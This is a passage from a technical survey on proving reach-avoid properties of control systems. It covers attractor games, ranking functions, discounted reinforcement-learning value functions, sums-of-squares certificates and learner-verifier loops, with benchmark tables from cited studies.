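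One unsafe step also breaks a safety proof, but the robot can often fix this easily by stopping before it takes that step. Stopping never helps it reach its goal. Stopping does not always work for safety either, since an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air and the robot on the conveyor belt cannot stop the belt. Safety is also not always easier to learn, and in Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft study, policies learned to dock more reliably than they learned to stay safe.

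### When both cost the same

The asymmetry disappears in one important case. In a finite game, two players take turns moving a token between finitely many states. One player wants to reach the target, and the other wants to keep the token away from it. The winning states for the first player form a set called the attractor, which a computer can find as follows:

1. Start with the target states.
2. Add every state where the first player moves next and has a move into the set.
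3. Add every state where the second player moves next and has only moves into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

From every remaining state, the second player can avoid the target forever. One player's reachability problem is therefore the other player's safety problem, and a single algorithm can solve both, as Giannetti (2024) does in *Games on Graphs*. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives a running time proportional to the number of moves in the game, and *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the same linear time for reachability and safety games.

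Finding the ranking function takes almost no extra computation, because the round in which a state joins the attractor can serve as its rank. Solving a reach-avoid game takes no longer either, since the computer only has to leave out the unsafe states.

However, this time is linear in the number of states, and a circuit with just 100 one-bit registers has about 10³⁰ states, too many for any computer to list. With infinitely many states, the procedure may never finish. Engineers therefore return to looking for compact functions that satisfy inequalities, and the difference between an invariant and a ranking function matters again.

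### Adding a clock

Adding a deadline also avoids the problem, because "arrive within N steps" is a safety property and an invariant can prove it. The state must then include a clock k of the steps left, and a pair (x, k) is unsafe if k has reached zero before arrival. The false solution for the walled corridor fails because cells 1 to 3 are all unsafe when k is zero.

The clock k is itself a ranking function, since it starts at a whole number N and falls by one at every step. Any reach-avoid certificate V also provides an invariant for the system with a clock, namely the set of pairs (x, k) with V(x) ≤ β and V(x) < m + kε. Each step from a state outside the target lowers V(x) by at least ε and m + kε by exactly ε, so the second inequality still holds. At k = 0 it would require V(x) < m, which is impossible outside the target. The starting states satisfy it if N is greater than (β − m)/ε.

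The extra work that the clock requires is a larger problem. A grid with a million points and a deadline of 1,000 steps needs a billion values. The designer also has to choose a deadline that the system can meet, and proving a tight deadline takes more careful calculation than proving that the system eventually reaches the target. If the insect population can start anywhere below 1, every run reaches the target, but no single deadline works for all of them.

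### Linear systems and computer programs

For stable linear systems, proving convergence is easy. If the next state is Ax for a fixed matrix A, the function V(x) = xᵀPx works whenever the matrix P satisfies

P − AᵀPA = I,

where I is the identity matrix. V then falls by exactly |x|² at every step. The equation is linear in the entries of P, and it has a unique solution if the system is stable. For the scalar system with next state 0.8x, it gives P = 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78. Twelve state variables lead to only 78 unknowns, because P is symmetric. Unsafe states can make this system harder to certify, since the starting set may not fit inside an ellipsoid V(x) ≤ β that avoids them.

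For computer programs, for example, whether progress is harder to prove than safety can depend on whether the proof covers one starting state or all of them. No algorithm can decide either safety or termination for every program. For a single input, termination is in one respect easier to prove, because running a program that stops for long enough proves that it stops, while no finite run of a program that continues forever can prove that it is safe.

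The comparison reverses when the claim covers infinitely many inputs. In computability theory, proving termination on all inputs is strictly harder than proving safety on all inputs. A computer can eventually find any safety violation that exists by trying more and more inputs for more and more steps. No similar search can settle whether a program terminates on every input. Finitely many runs cannot confirm that it does, and running it for a finite time cannot in general show that it will run forever on a particular input.

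A reach-avoid certificate usually covers infinitely many starting states, so it resembles the second case, but many control problems are easier. Suppose the starting set is closed and bounded, the dynamics under the policy are continuous, the target is open and the unsafe set is closed. If every run reaches the target safely, then starting states close enough to a given one also reach the target within the number of steps that one takes. Because the starting set is compact, a single bound on the number of steps then holds for every starting state.

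### Synthesis times by requirement

If progress is harder to prove, finding its certificates might be expected to take longer. The benchmarks in *Fossil 2.0* do not show a clear pattern. The tool trains neural networks as certificates and uses a solver to check them. This table gives the average time of successful runs and the success rate over ten runs for its continuous-time systems:

| Requirement | Two state variables | Three state variables | Eight state variables |
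|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.25 s, 100% | 0.45 s, 100% | – |
| Convergence from a given starting set | – | 42 s, 100% | – |
| Safety | – | 12 s, 90% | 124 s, 70% |
| Stabilisation with safety | 0.19 s, 90% | 2.7 s, 90% | – |
| Reach-avoid | 6.6 s, 100% | 15 s, 90% | – |
| Reach-avoid-stay | 1.3 s, 100% | 29 s, 100% | – |
| Reach-avoid-stay, both sets fixed | 25 s and 28 s, 100% | – | – |

On systems with three variables, safety and reach-avoid took similar times and had the same success rate. Stability was much faster than either. Safety also had the slowest and least reliable result, but on a system with eight variables.

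These numbers are better evidence of the tool's range than of how hard each requirement is to prove, because the systems, sets and networks differ from one benchmark to the next. For example, stabilisation with safety is a stricter requirement than safety alone, yet with three variables it took less than a quarter of the time. The averages also leave out failed runs. The tool stops after 25 rounds of training and checking for most requirements, but allows 100 for stabilisation with safety and for reach-avoid-stay with both sets fixed, because these need two functions. When one of its solvers, dReal, checks a Lyapunov function, the user has to exclude a small region around the resting point, where the function's decrease shrinks to zero.

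Edwards and colleagues report an experiment on the same systems that bears more directly on progress. When their software also had to learn a controller, training only to satisfy the certificate's conditions was not reliable enough for requirements that include reaching a target. They added a training term that rewards motion towards the origin, which usually lies in the target. Across 60 runs on six systems, this raised the success rate from 80% to 97% and cut the average time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds. They report no comparable test for safety alone, so the experiment does not show that safety would have needed less help.

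### Invariants and ranking functions in one network

*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer comparison, from hardware verification. It tests safety, liveness and combinations of the two on the same eleven circuit designs, although with different requirements for each. A single network represents both the invariant and the ranking function.

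It first translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that follows the circuit and marks some of its own states as accepting. A run violates the requirement exactly when the automaton can visit accepting states infinitely often. The combined state x records both the circuit's registers and the automaton's state. The network V takes whole-number values and has to satisfy

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state,
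- V never rises on a step from a state with V(x) ≤ β,
- V falls by at least 1 on such a step if the automaton is in an accepting state.

The states with V(x) ≤ β form the invariant, and V is the ranking function on them. Because the circuit has finitely many states, V has a lowest value, so no run from a starting state can visit accepting states infinitely often.

One of their examples is effectively a reach-avoid problem. A counter starts at 0 and rises by one per step. Signal a is on while the counter is below 60, signal b is on at 60, and a must stay on until b comes on. The automaton is in an accepting state while it waits for b, and V falls from 61 to 1 as the counter rises from 0 to 60. If a went off too early, the automaton would enter another accepting state and stay there for ever. V cannot fall for ever, so this state must have a value above β. The conditions therefore keep unsafe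 states out of the invariant, although none of them refers to unsafe states explicitly.

The tests covered 634 tasks, with a limit of five hours per task. The other three tools are established or competition-winning programs that do not use neural networks:

| Tool | Safety (206 tasks) | Liveness (219 tasks) | Both (209 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 190 | 192 | 172 |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 |
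| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 |
| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 |

Every tool solved a smaller share of the liveness tasks than of the safety tasks. The gap was largest for ABC, which solved 100% of the safety tasks but 36% of the liveness tasks. It was small for the neural method, which solved 92% and 88%. The neural method was faster than the best competing tool on 66% of the liveness tasks and 61% of the combined tasks. It did not beat the older tools on safety alone, though most of those tasks took less than a second.

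This supports the view that progress is harder to prove, but part of the gap may have other causes. Developers have spent decades improving tools for safety, which hardware verification competitions have traditionally emphasised. The safety requirements in this collection may also be easier. rIC3 and ABC solved a larger share of the tasks combining safety and liveness than of the pure liveness tasks, so combining the two did not always make a task harder.

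The results for single designs vary even more. On the i2cS design, the neural method solved all 20 liveness tasks but only 4 of 20 safety tasks. On the LS design, it solved all 16 safety tasks and all 32 combined tasks but none of the 16 liveness tasks. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the designs as standard textbook hardware and caution that the results may not hold for other verification tasks.

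## Learning the reach-avoid value function by reinforcement learning

A grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so for larger systems researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, mostly in a simulator. The program needs the margins l and g and sampled steps, but not a formula for the dynamics.

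Standard reinforcement learning gives every step a cost (or a reward) and optimises the discounted sum c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The reach-avoid payoff depends on the best moment of arrival and on the worst safety margin up to that moment, so it is not a sum.

### Why a sum of costs is a proxy

A common substitute is a cost of −1 for reaching the target and a penalty for touching anything unsafe. Suppose the robot is again on the left of three squares, with the unsafe square in the middle and the target on the right, and the run ends at the target. With γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1, driving through the unsafe square has a total cost of 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.85, while staying put has a cost of 0, so the lowest-cost policy is unsafe. With a penalty of 1, driving through has a total cost of 0.05, so the robot stays where it is. The designer has to find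 a penalty that works, which depends on γ and the layout.

Hsu and colleagues compared the two objectives on the particle that climbs at constant speed, this time with three obstacles. They trained 50 networks for each version, with 400,000 updates per network. Training on the sum of costs produced a decent reach-avoid set with a penalty of 1 but not with 0.1, and even with a penalty of 1 the particle often passed close to obstacles. Training on the reach-avoid payoff led to a higher final success rate than the sum with a penalty of 1, and it converged much faster than the sum with a penalty of 0.1.

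In a second layout, with two thin obstacles, the sum of costs worked only near the target. Ending each run at the first collision helped at the sides, but in the middle the particle still hit the obstacles. The objective no longer explained these collisions, because under that rule reaching the target later cannot make up for a collision. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the value changes too abruptly at the obstacles for the network to learn what lies beyond them.

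If the state includes a clock, the expected sum of rewards can exactly equal the probability of reaching the target safely before the deadline. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) achieves this by freezing the system as soon as it enters the target or the unsafe set, and giving a reward of 1 if it is in the target when time runs out. However, this sum doesn't measure how far the system stayed from danger, and the program receives no reward until a run succeeds.

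### The discounted recursion

Learning algorithms for sums come with convergence proofs, and these proofs rely on a property that the undiscounted reach-avoid recursion lacks. Write B[V] for the result of applying the right-hand side of a recursion to a function V. The recursion is a contraction if, for any two bounded functions V and W,

max |B[V] − B[W]| ≤ γ · max |V − W|

with γ below 1. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated application leads to it from any starting guess. Maxima and minima never widen the gap between two functions, but they need not narrow it. In the walled corridor, the value function and the false solution differ by 1.5 in cells 1 to 3, and the undiscounted recursion leaves both unchanged.

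Hsu and colleagues therefore add a discounted term:

V(x) = (1 − γ) max{ l(x), g(x) } + γ max{ g(x), min{ l(x), minᵤ V(f(x, u)) } }.

They interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the current step, which would leave the payoff max{l, g}. The next state's value enters the update only through a term weighted by γ, so each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its size.

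In the corridor without the wall, the recursion gives these values:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.9 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.52 | −0.168 | 1.3 |
| γ = 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.08 | 0.536 | 1.6 |
| γ = 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For example, cell 2 at γ = 0.9 gets 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. The values now rise with distance from the target, so a policy that picks the lowest next value moves left from cells 1, 2 and 3 and no longer stalls.

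With the wall in place and γ = 0.9, cells 1 to 3 have the values 1, 1.1 and 1.29. The false solution of −0.5 is gone, and an iteration that starts from it raises all three values above zero within four rounds.

### A decrease condition from discounting

The discounted recursion also proves progress, which the undiscounted one could not do. Suppose V(x) ≤ 0 at a state outside the target. Then l(x) is positive, so the first term of the recursion is positive and the second must be negative. This is possible only if g(x) is negative, which makes x safe, and if the best next value V′ is negative too. In that case V(x) ≥ (1 − γ)l(x) + γV′, and rearranging gives

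V(x) − V′ ≥ (1 − γ)(l(x) − V(x)) / γ.

For any β < 0, the right-hand side is at least (1 − γ)|β|/γ wherever V(x) ≤ β outside the target, so this positive number can serve as ε. At unsafe states, V ≥ g > 0, so α = 0 works. V also has a lower bound if g has one. Together with the policy that picks the lowest next value, V is therefore a reach-avoid certificate for every starting set on which V(x) ≤ β. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, V falls by 0.352, 0.28 and 0.2 in the three steps from cell 3 to cell 0.

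The argument still works if V(x) is larger than the right-hand side of the recursion. A neural network that satisfied this inequality at every state would be a proof. Training makes the inequality hold approximately, at the states the program visits.

### Cautious sets and slow convergence

In the table, V is zero or less in cells 0 and 1 at γ = 0.5, in cells 0 to 2 at γ = 0.8, and in cells 0 to 3 at γ = 0.9. Hsu and colleagues prove that, in general, the set where V is zero or less for a smaller γ lies inside the set for a larger γ, and that all these sets lie inside the true reach-avoid set. A smaller γ gives more weight to max{l, g}, the payoff for stopping at once. This payoff is never better than the best payoff, so the extra weight can only raise V. As γ approaches 1, the sets fill the whole reach-avoid set, provided that this set has an interior and V is not flat anywhere along its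 zero level.

Because the set is cautious, certifying cells farther from the target requires a γ closer to 1, which weakens the contraction. In a longer corridor with the same margins, certifying a cell k steps from the target requires 1 − γ to be at most roughly 2/(k(k + 3)). For k = 99, γ must be at least about 0.9998. The contraction guarantees that the error falls to a tenth of its initial value within 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but only within about 11,500 rounds at γ = 0.9998.

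Hsu and colleagues found the same problem with neural networks. Training that started with γ as high as 0.99 was extremely slow, and the network did not learn the value function well. In some of their experiments, they therefore started γ at 0.8 and halved its distance to 1 at regular intervals, up to 0.999999.

### Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a number Q(x, u) for every state and input. This number is the value of applying u at x and choosing the best inputs afterwards. Whenever the system moves from x to x′ under input u, the algorithm computes

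y = (1 − γ) max{ l(x), g(x) } + γ max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min Q(x′, u′) } },

where the inner minimum runs over all inputs u′, and moves Q(x, u) part of the way towards y. (The convergence theorem in the paper prints a maximum over inputs at this point, but the recursion behind it minimises.)

On a finite grid, Q converges to the discounted values with probability 1 if the program keeps trying every input at every state and its steps towards y shrink at the right rate. The steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. For the climbing particle, Hsu and colleagues used a table with 81 × 241 cells. The computed set started close to the target and grew as γ increased, but it always stayed inside the true set.

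Like any other grid, a table grows exponentially with the system's dimension, so a neural network replaces it for larger systems. Hsu and colleagues used a double deep Q-network, which computes y using a second, slowly updated copy of the network. Neither the convergence proof nor the guarantee that the set is cautious covers this version. Even for the particle, the network's set crossed the true boundary in places.

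### False successes

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of larger system in 2021. The first is a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and can only steer. It has to reach a small circle without leaving a larger one around it. They tested one version that turns tightly and one that turns widely. The second is a lunar lander, a standard simulated spacecraft that can fire its left, right or main engine, or none. The third is a pursuit game in which one car tries to reach a target while another car tries to catch the first.

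They simulated the learned policy from many starting states and compared each outcome with the sign of the learned value. A false success is a state from which the network predicts safe arrival but the policy fails.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, tight turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Dubins car, wide turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
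| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The exact discounted value function would have no false successes, so these errors come from the approximation. Each network had only three layers of 512 neurons, and larger networks or later algorithms may well do better. The kind of error matters more than these particular rates, because we can't tell from training results alone which predicted successes are false.

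### Checking by simulation

Hsu and colleagues respond by treating the network as an "untrusted oracle": they use it to choose inputs but ignore its predictions. To decide whether to accept a state, they run the learned policy from that state in the simulator, which is called a rollout, and check whether it reaches the goal safely. For the two Dubins cars, this reduced the false-success rate to zero, with false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%. A poor policy doesn't make the check less reliable, but it does mean that fewer states are accepted.

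The zero holds by construction, because the same simulator produces both the prediction and the outcome. On a real vehicle, the check is only as reliable as the simulator. For the system xₜ₊₁ = 1.01xₜ + 0.01(uₜ + dₜ) from the last section, a simulator that leaves out the disturbance d predicts that full control to the left brings the system safely from x = 0.7 to the target in 191 steps. Under a constant disturbance of 0.5, the same control moves the system from 0.7 to 0.702 in the first step, and the system keeps drifting away from the target.

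An opponent causes the same difficulty. In the pursuit game, the rollout used the learned policies of both cars, so a win showed only that the attacker beats this particular defender. Hsu and colleagues then tested all 59,049 sequences the defender could form by choosing one of three steering inputs in each of ten time intervals. In 33% of the sampled states where the attacker had won the rollout, at least one sequence stopped it. Where the attacker had lost, the search changed the outcome in only 1.2% of states.

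### A value function without jumps

Li and colleagues change what is discounted. They multiply both margins by γ at every step, so that the payoff of a run becomes

minₙ max{ γⁿl(xₙ), g(x₀), γg(x₁), …, γⁿg(xₙ) }.

A positive factor cannot change a sign, so V(x) < 0 now holds exactly on the reach-avoid set, whatever the value of γ. The recursion is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), γ · (best next V) } },

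where the best next value is the lowest one that the controller can guarantee against the worst disturbance. This recursion is a contraction as well. In the open corridor at γ = 0.9, cells 0 to 3 get −1, −0.9, −0.81 and −0.729. At γ = 0.5 they get −1, −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, which still gives the right set. There is no need to raise γ towards 1 during training.

A second advantage of discounting is that it can make the value function continuous. In the example with the disturbance, the undiscounted value function jumps at x = 0.5, where the reach-avoid set ends. Suppose one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. After t steps, two nearby starting states may be Lᵗ times as far apart, but the payoff weights this difference by γᵗ. If γL < 1, the difference in value is therefore at most a constant multiple of the distance between the starting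 states. This property, called Lipschitz continuity, makes the function easier for a neural network to approximate. Here L = 1.01, so any γ below about 0.990 is small enough. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the training error fell quickly when γL < 1. A smaller γ also led to policies that reached the goal sooner.

With this recursion, states from which the robot reaches the target very late are hard to distinguish from safe states from which it never does. In the walled corridor, cells 1 to 3 have the value 0 because the robot can stay safe there forever but cannot reach the target. A state from which it arrives very late has a value just below 0. At γ = 0.5, a start 99 steps from the target has a value of about −10⁻³⁰, which no neural network can distinguish from 0. Li and colleagues report that a small γ made their learned sets too small for this reason, and they settled on 0.95.

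The iteration can also err in the other direction, by marking losing cells as winning. If it starts from the false solution of −0.5 in the walled corridor, the values rise towards 0 but stay negative after any number of rounds, so all three cells remain marked as winning whenever it stops. Hsu and colleagues' recursion gives the correct sign after four rounds. On a grid, starting from max{l, g} avoids the problem because the values then only fall and never drop below the true ones, but a neural network's values can err in either direction.

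El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, prove a similar result in continuous time. They state that earlier work achieved either a contraction or the exact meaning of the sign, but not both. But Li and colleagues had already achieved both in discrete time for the full reach-avoid problem, whereas the newer operator covers only reaching a target.

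### Certifying a neighbourhood

Li and colleagues do not trust the learned value either, since training often ends with a small error and a wrong solution. They add a check that covers every disturbance and a whole ball of starting states. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

1. Run the learned policy in the simulator from the centre of the ball, without any disturbance, and record the states and inputs.
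2. Compute how far a disturbed run with the same inputs could be from the recorded one. If Δₜ is this distance at step t, then Δ₀ is the radius of the ball and Δₜ₊₁ = LΔₜ + KD. Here D is the largest disturbance and K limits how far a unit of disturbance can shift the next state.
3. Look for a step at which every state within that distance lies in the target, with every state within the corresponding distance safe at all steps up to then.

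If such a step exists, the recorded inputs bring every state in the ball safely to the target. Unlike a rollout, this is a proof about the model with its disturbances, and it allows for some error in measuring the current state. The second version replaces the distances with convex optimisation problems, which search for the worst state the disturbances can produce. It takes longer but can certify more states. In the examples, both versions could run about ten times per second.

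The check is conservative because it fixes the inputs in advance, while a real controller would react to the disturbance. In the example above, disturbed runs from one starting state spread out until, after about 70 steps, they cover a range as wide as the target. Fixed inputs must bring all of them into the target before then, which is impossible from starting states above about −0.25, although the true reach-avoid set extends to 0.5.

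Li and colleagues tested their method on a drone race with twelve state variables and a simulated highway with ten. One drone has to overtake another on the way through a gate, without entering the airflow below it, while the other drone's acceleration is partly unpredictable. On the highway, a car overtakes one vehicle and avoids another that is coming towards it. Simulated runs with random disturbances had these success rates:

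| Starting states | Drone race | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reach-avoid set | 88.9% | 99.2% |
| Certified set | 100% | 100% |

About one in nine runs from the drone's learned set failed under random disturbances, even though these are milder than the worst case. Li and colleagues also flew real drones from 50 certified states and report that every overtaking manoeuvre succeeded. They excluded a few crashes, which they attributed to weak batteries and position-tracking camera failures. The model does not include these problems, so the certificate does not cover them.

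### Random systems and minimum cost

When the next state is random, the aim is to find the probability of reaching the target safely. Hoshino and Nakahira's exact sum gives this probability for a deadline, and in continuous time the probability satisfies a differential equation. Such equations are often solved by training a network until its error in the equation is small at many sampled points. This can fail badly for reach-avoid because any constant function has zero derivatives and so satisfies the equation exactly. Only the conditions at the edges of the target and the unsafe set rule it out. Training can therefore end near a constant function with a small error almost everywhere, much like the false solutions of the undiscounted recursion.

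Hoshino and Nakahira avoid this by learning from simulated runs first and giving the differential equation more weight later. They report that this recovers the correct probabilities in a one-dimensional test where the equation alone leads to a wrong solution. They also applied the method to a drifting-car problem with eight variables, including the time left.

Many tasks also involve a running cost. A warehouse vehicle should reach its loading dock without hitting anyone and use as little battery power as possible. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cheapest policy whose probability of safe arrival is at least p. (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine rewards and safety in one value function, but without a target set.)

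Pan and colleagues start from a recursion by Xue for a function v. It is 1 in the target, 0 in the unsafe set, and γ times its expected next value everywhere else. For a given policy, v is never above the probability of safe arrival, so v(x) ≥ p is a proof. They describe two difficulties with learning it:

- If the program may also adjust γ, it can let γ go to zero. The recursion still holds, but v vanishes outside the target and the bound is worthless.
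- Even with a fixed γ, the signal is sparse. Outside the target, the program learns nothing until a run arrives, and a program that also minimises cost may settle for staying near its starting point.

Their replacement resembles Li and colleagues' recursion, with an average over next states:

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), γ · E[V(next state)] } }.

The target margin l is −M inside the target and positive outside, and g is M at unsafe states and −M elsewhere. Where the program still predicts failure, l limits the value, so the program can learn from a well-chosen l which states are closer to the target. If V(x) is negative, the probability of reaching the target safely from x is at least −V(x)/M.

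This bound can be very loose. If the policy is certain to arrive after 50 steps and γ = 0.9, then −V/M is 0.9⁵⁰, so the bound guarantees only a 0.5% chance of arriving. Failures also lower the bound. One step before the end, with a 90% chance of reaching the target and a 10% chance of entering an unsafe state, −V/M is 0.8γ. Pan and colleagues therefore divide −V/M by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. In the 50-step example, this gives the correct probability of 100%. But a second network estimates the average, and an estimate that is too low inflates the probability. Pan and colleagues therefore use the result to guide training and do not claim it as a certified bound.

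In simulations by Pan and colleagues, the denser signal raised the share of runs that reached the target from 32% to 94% for a hopping robot and from 44% to 80% for a running one, with the same amount of training and the same correction for discounting. Both robots had random noise in their motors. When the required probability p was 0, the hopping robot barely moved, so its cost was low but it rarely succeeded. Values of p from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while higher values increased the cost sharply for little gain. Pan and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for the training objective, but not that this policy meets the required probability.

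## Finding certificates by convex optimisation and by training with a verifier

A learned value function can violate its recursion at states that training never visited, so it is not a proof by itself. Two methods produce certificates whose inequalities hold at every state. One restricts the certificate to polynomials, so that an optimisation program can find it and prove its inequalities at the same time. The other trains a neural network as the certificate and uses a separate program, the verifier, to search for states where it violates the inequalities.

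### Sums of squares

It is hard to check whether a polynomial in many variables is ever negative, but much easier to check whether it is a sum of squares, which would guarantee that it is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1.

A computer finds such a form by writing the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z lists products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix. For x² − 2x + 2, z is (1, x) and Q has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some matching Q is positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀQv is at least zero for every vector v. Searching for Q is a semidefinite program. It is convex, because the average of two solutions is also a solution, and solvers handle such problems efficiently. A failed search doesn't prove that the polynomial is negative somewhere, since some polynomials are never negative but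 still aren't sums of squares, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

A certificate's inequalities have to hold only in parts of the state space, and multipliers take care of this. Take the scalar system with next state 0.8x and target |x| ≤ 0.1 again, now with V(x) = x². One step lowers V by 0.36x², and this has to be at least ε wherever x² ≥ 0.01. It is enough to find a sum of squares s(x) for which

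0.36x² − ε − s(x)(x² − 0.01)

is also a sum of squares. The constant s = 0.36 leaves 0.0036 − ε, so ε = 0.0036 works. The other two conditions hold with β = 1 and α = 4.

This version requires V to decrease everywhere outside the target. Requiring the decrease only at states with V(x) ≤ β would need a second multiplier. Both that multiplier and V are unknown, so their product would make the problem non-convex.

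Prajna and Rantzer set out programs of this kind for continuous time in *Convex Programs for Temporal Verification of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2007). For safety, they look for a barrier function that does not rise at any state, which keeps the conditions linear in the unknown function. For reachability, they use a density over the states, which proves only that at least one run from the starting set reaches the target. To prove that every run reaches it, they again need a function that falls at every safe state outside the target. Guidance-barrier functions later removed that requirement.

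### An unknown policy

If the policy is also unknown, the decrease condition contains V(f(x, π(x))), which multiplies the coefficients of V by those of π. For example, if V(x) = ax², the next state is x + u, and the policy is u = kx, then this term is a(1 + k)²x².

The loss of convexity comes from the problem itself, not just from the notation. Suppose one policy takes the point robot from (3, 0) around the upper side of the disc, and its mirror image takes it around the lower side. Both reach the goal safely, but their average drives the robot straight along the axis into the disc.

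In continuous time, if the input enters the dynamics linearly, designers can alternate between two convex programs, solving for V with the policy fixed and then for the policy with V fixed. The result depends on the first guess. In discrete time, solving for the policy is not a convex problem even with V fixed, because V(f(x, u)) contains powers of u such as u² and u³.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over the inputs. Their function v must grow by a factor λ > 1 under some input at each safe state outside the target. They replace this with

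E[v(f(x, u))] ≥ λv(x),

where E is the average over inputs drawn at random, for example uniformly from the permitted range. If the average satisfies the inequality, at least one input does too. Averaging also removes u from the expression. For inputs between −1 and 1, u averages to 0 and u² to 1/3, and what remains is linear in the coefficients of v. With the margins g and l, the program looks for sums of squares s₁ and s₂ such that

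E[v(f(x, u))] − λv(x) + s₁(x)g(x) − s₂(x)l(x)

is a sum of squares. A similar constraint keeps v at or below zero at the unsafe states within one step of the safe set. Among all solutions, the program picks the one with the largest integral of v over the safe set, which tends to make the certified set v(x) > 0 large.

If the safe set and the target are open, a state is in the reach-avoid set exactly when random inputs would bring it safely to the target with a probability above zero. This is because inputs close to a successful sequence also succeed, and random inputs have some chance of falling that close. In practice, polynomials of limited degree miss some of these states, because the average over inputs counts bad inputs as much as good ones.

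In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the state x moves to x + 0.01(−x − x² + u) at each step, where the control u is between −1 and 1. The safe set is |x| < 1, and the target is between 0.5 and 0.7. With a polynomial of degree 4, the program took 1.78 seconds and certified the states from 0.14 to 0.93. This is about 39% of the true reach-avoid set, which is the whole safe set because u = 1 moves any state below 0.5 up to the target and u = −1 moves any state above 0.7 down to it.

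To certify more, Wu and colleagues shift the probabilities towards better inputs:

1. At sampled states, try a list of inputs and record the one that gives the highest next value of v.
2. Fit a polynomial policy to these inputs.
3. Give most of the probability to inputs near the fitted policy and spread the rest over the full range.
4. Solve for a new v and repeat, with less probability spread over the full range each time.

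A poor fit only makes the certified set smaller; it cannot produce a false certificate, because an average never exceeds the best value. In the example, five rounds extended the set to the range from −0.72 to 0.95, which is 83% of the true set, and took 8.75 seconds in total.

The following table gives the certified share of the safe set for larger systems, estimated from a million random states.

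| System | State variables | Degree of v | Single program | With repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 8 | 70% in 4 s | 80% in 111 s |
| Predators and prey | 2 | 8 | 84% in 4 s | 90% in 53 s |
| Oscillator | 3 | 8 | 42% in 188 s | 69% in 765 s |
| Four-variable test system | 4 | 4 | 84% in 5 s | over 99% in 49 s |
| Six-variable test system | 6 | 4 | 66% in 157 s | 74% in 2,402 s |

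The degree of the polynomials matters as much as the number of variables. Inserting the dynamics into v multiplies the degree of v by that of the dynamics, so the three-variable oscillator, with cubic dynamics, gives polynomials of degree 24 and a matrix Q with up to 455 rows. The four-variable system gives degree 12 and at most 210 rows, and its program was about 40 times faster.

Random inputs help most when the fitted policy is poor. On one two-variable system with a rough fit, the method certified 57% of the safe set, compared with 43% for a version that used only the fitted policy. With a finer fit, the method certified 60% and the other version 61%.

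The same averaging took 4.9 seconds to certify a 12-variable weather model for safety alone. However, all of these systems have polynomial dynamics, and none has a neural network policy.

### The learner-verifier loop

A neural certificate can handle a neural policy. The usual way to find one is a learner-verifier loop, known in the literature as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. The learner trains V on sampled states, often together with the policy, until no sample violates the conditions.
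2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a violation.
3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples, and training resumes.
4. If none exists, the loop stops, and V is a certificate.

The training loss adds up the violations of the three conditions. With x′ for the next state under the policy and δ for a small extra margin, it is a weighted sum of

- max{0, V(x) − β + δ}, averaged over sampled starting states,
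- max{0, α − V(x) + δ}, averaged over sampled unsafe states,
- max{0, V(x′) − V(x) + ε + δ}, averaged over sampled states outside the target with V(x) ≤ β.

Each term is zero when its condition holds by at least the margin. The last term also trains the policy, because x′ depends on the policy.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier works surprisingly well on many problems. The final proof does not depend on how V was trained, but the loop between learner and verifier is not guaranteed to end.

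Some researchers leave out the verifier, hoping that violations of the certificate's conditions will become rarer as the training data grow. In 2022, Dawson, Qin and colleagues trained a neural Lyapunov-barrier function and built controllers from it without formally verifying it. Mandal and colleagues object that a certificate trained only on data gives no rigorous guarantee.

Sampling can easily miss a violation. With four state variables, a box with sides 1/32 as long as those of the state space fills about a millionth of the space, and a million random samples have a 39% chance of all missing it. With twelve variables, even a box with sides a third as long as those of the state space fills only about two millionths of the space.

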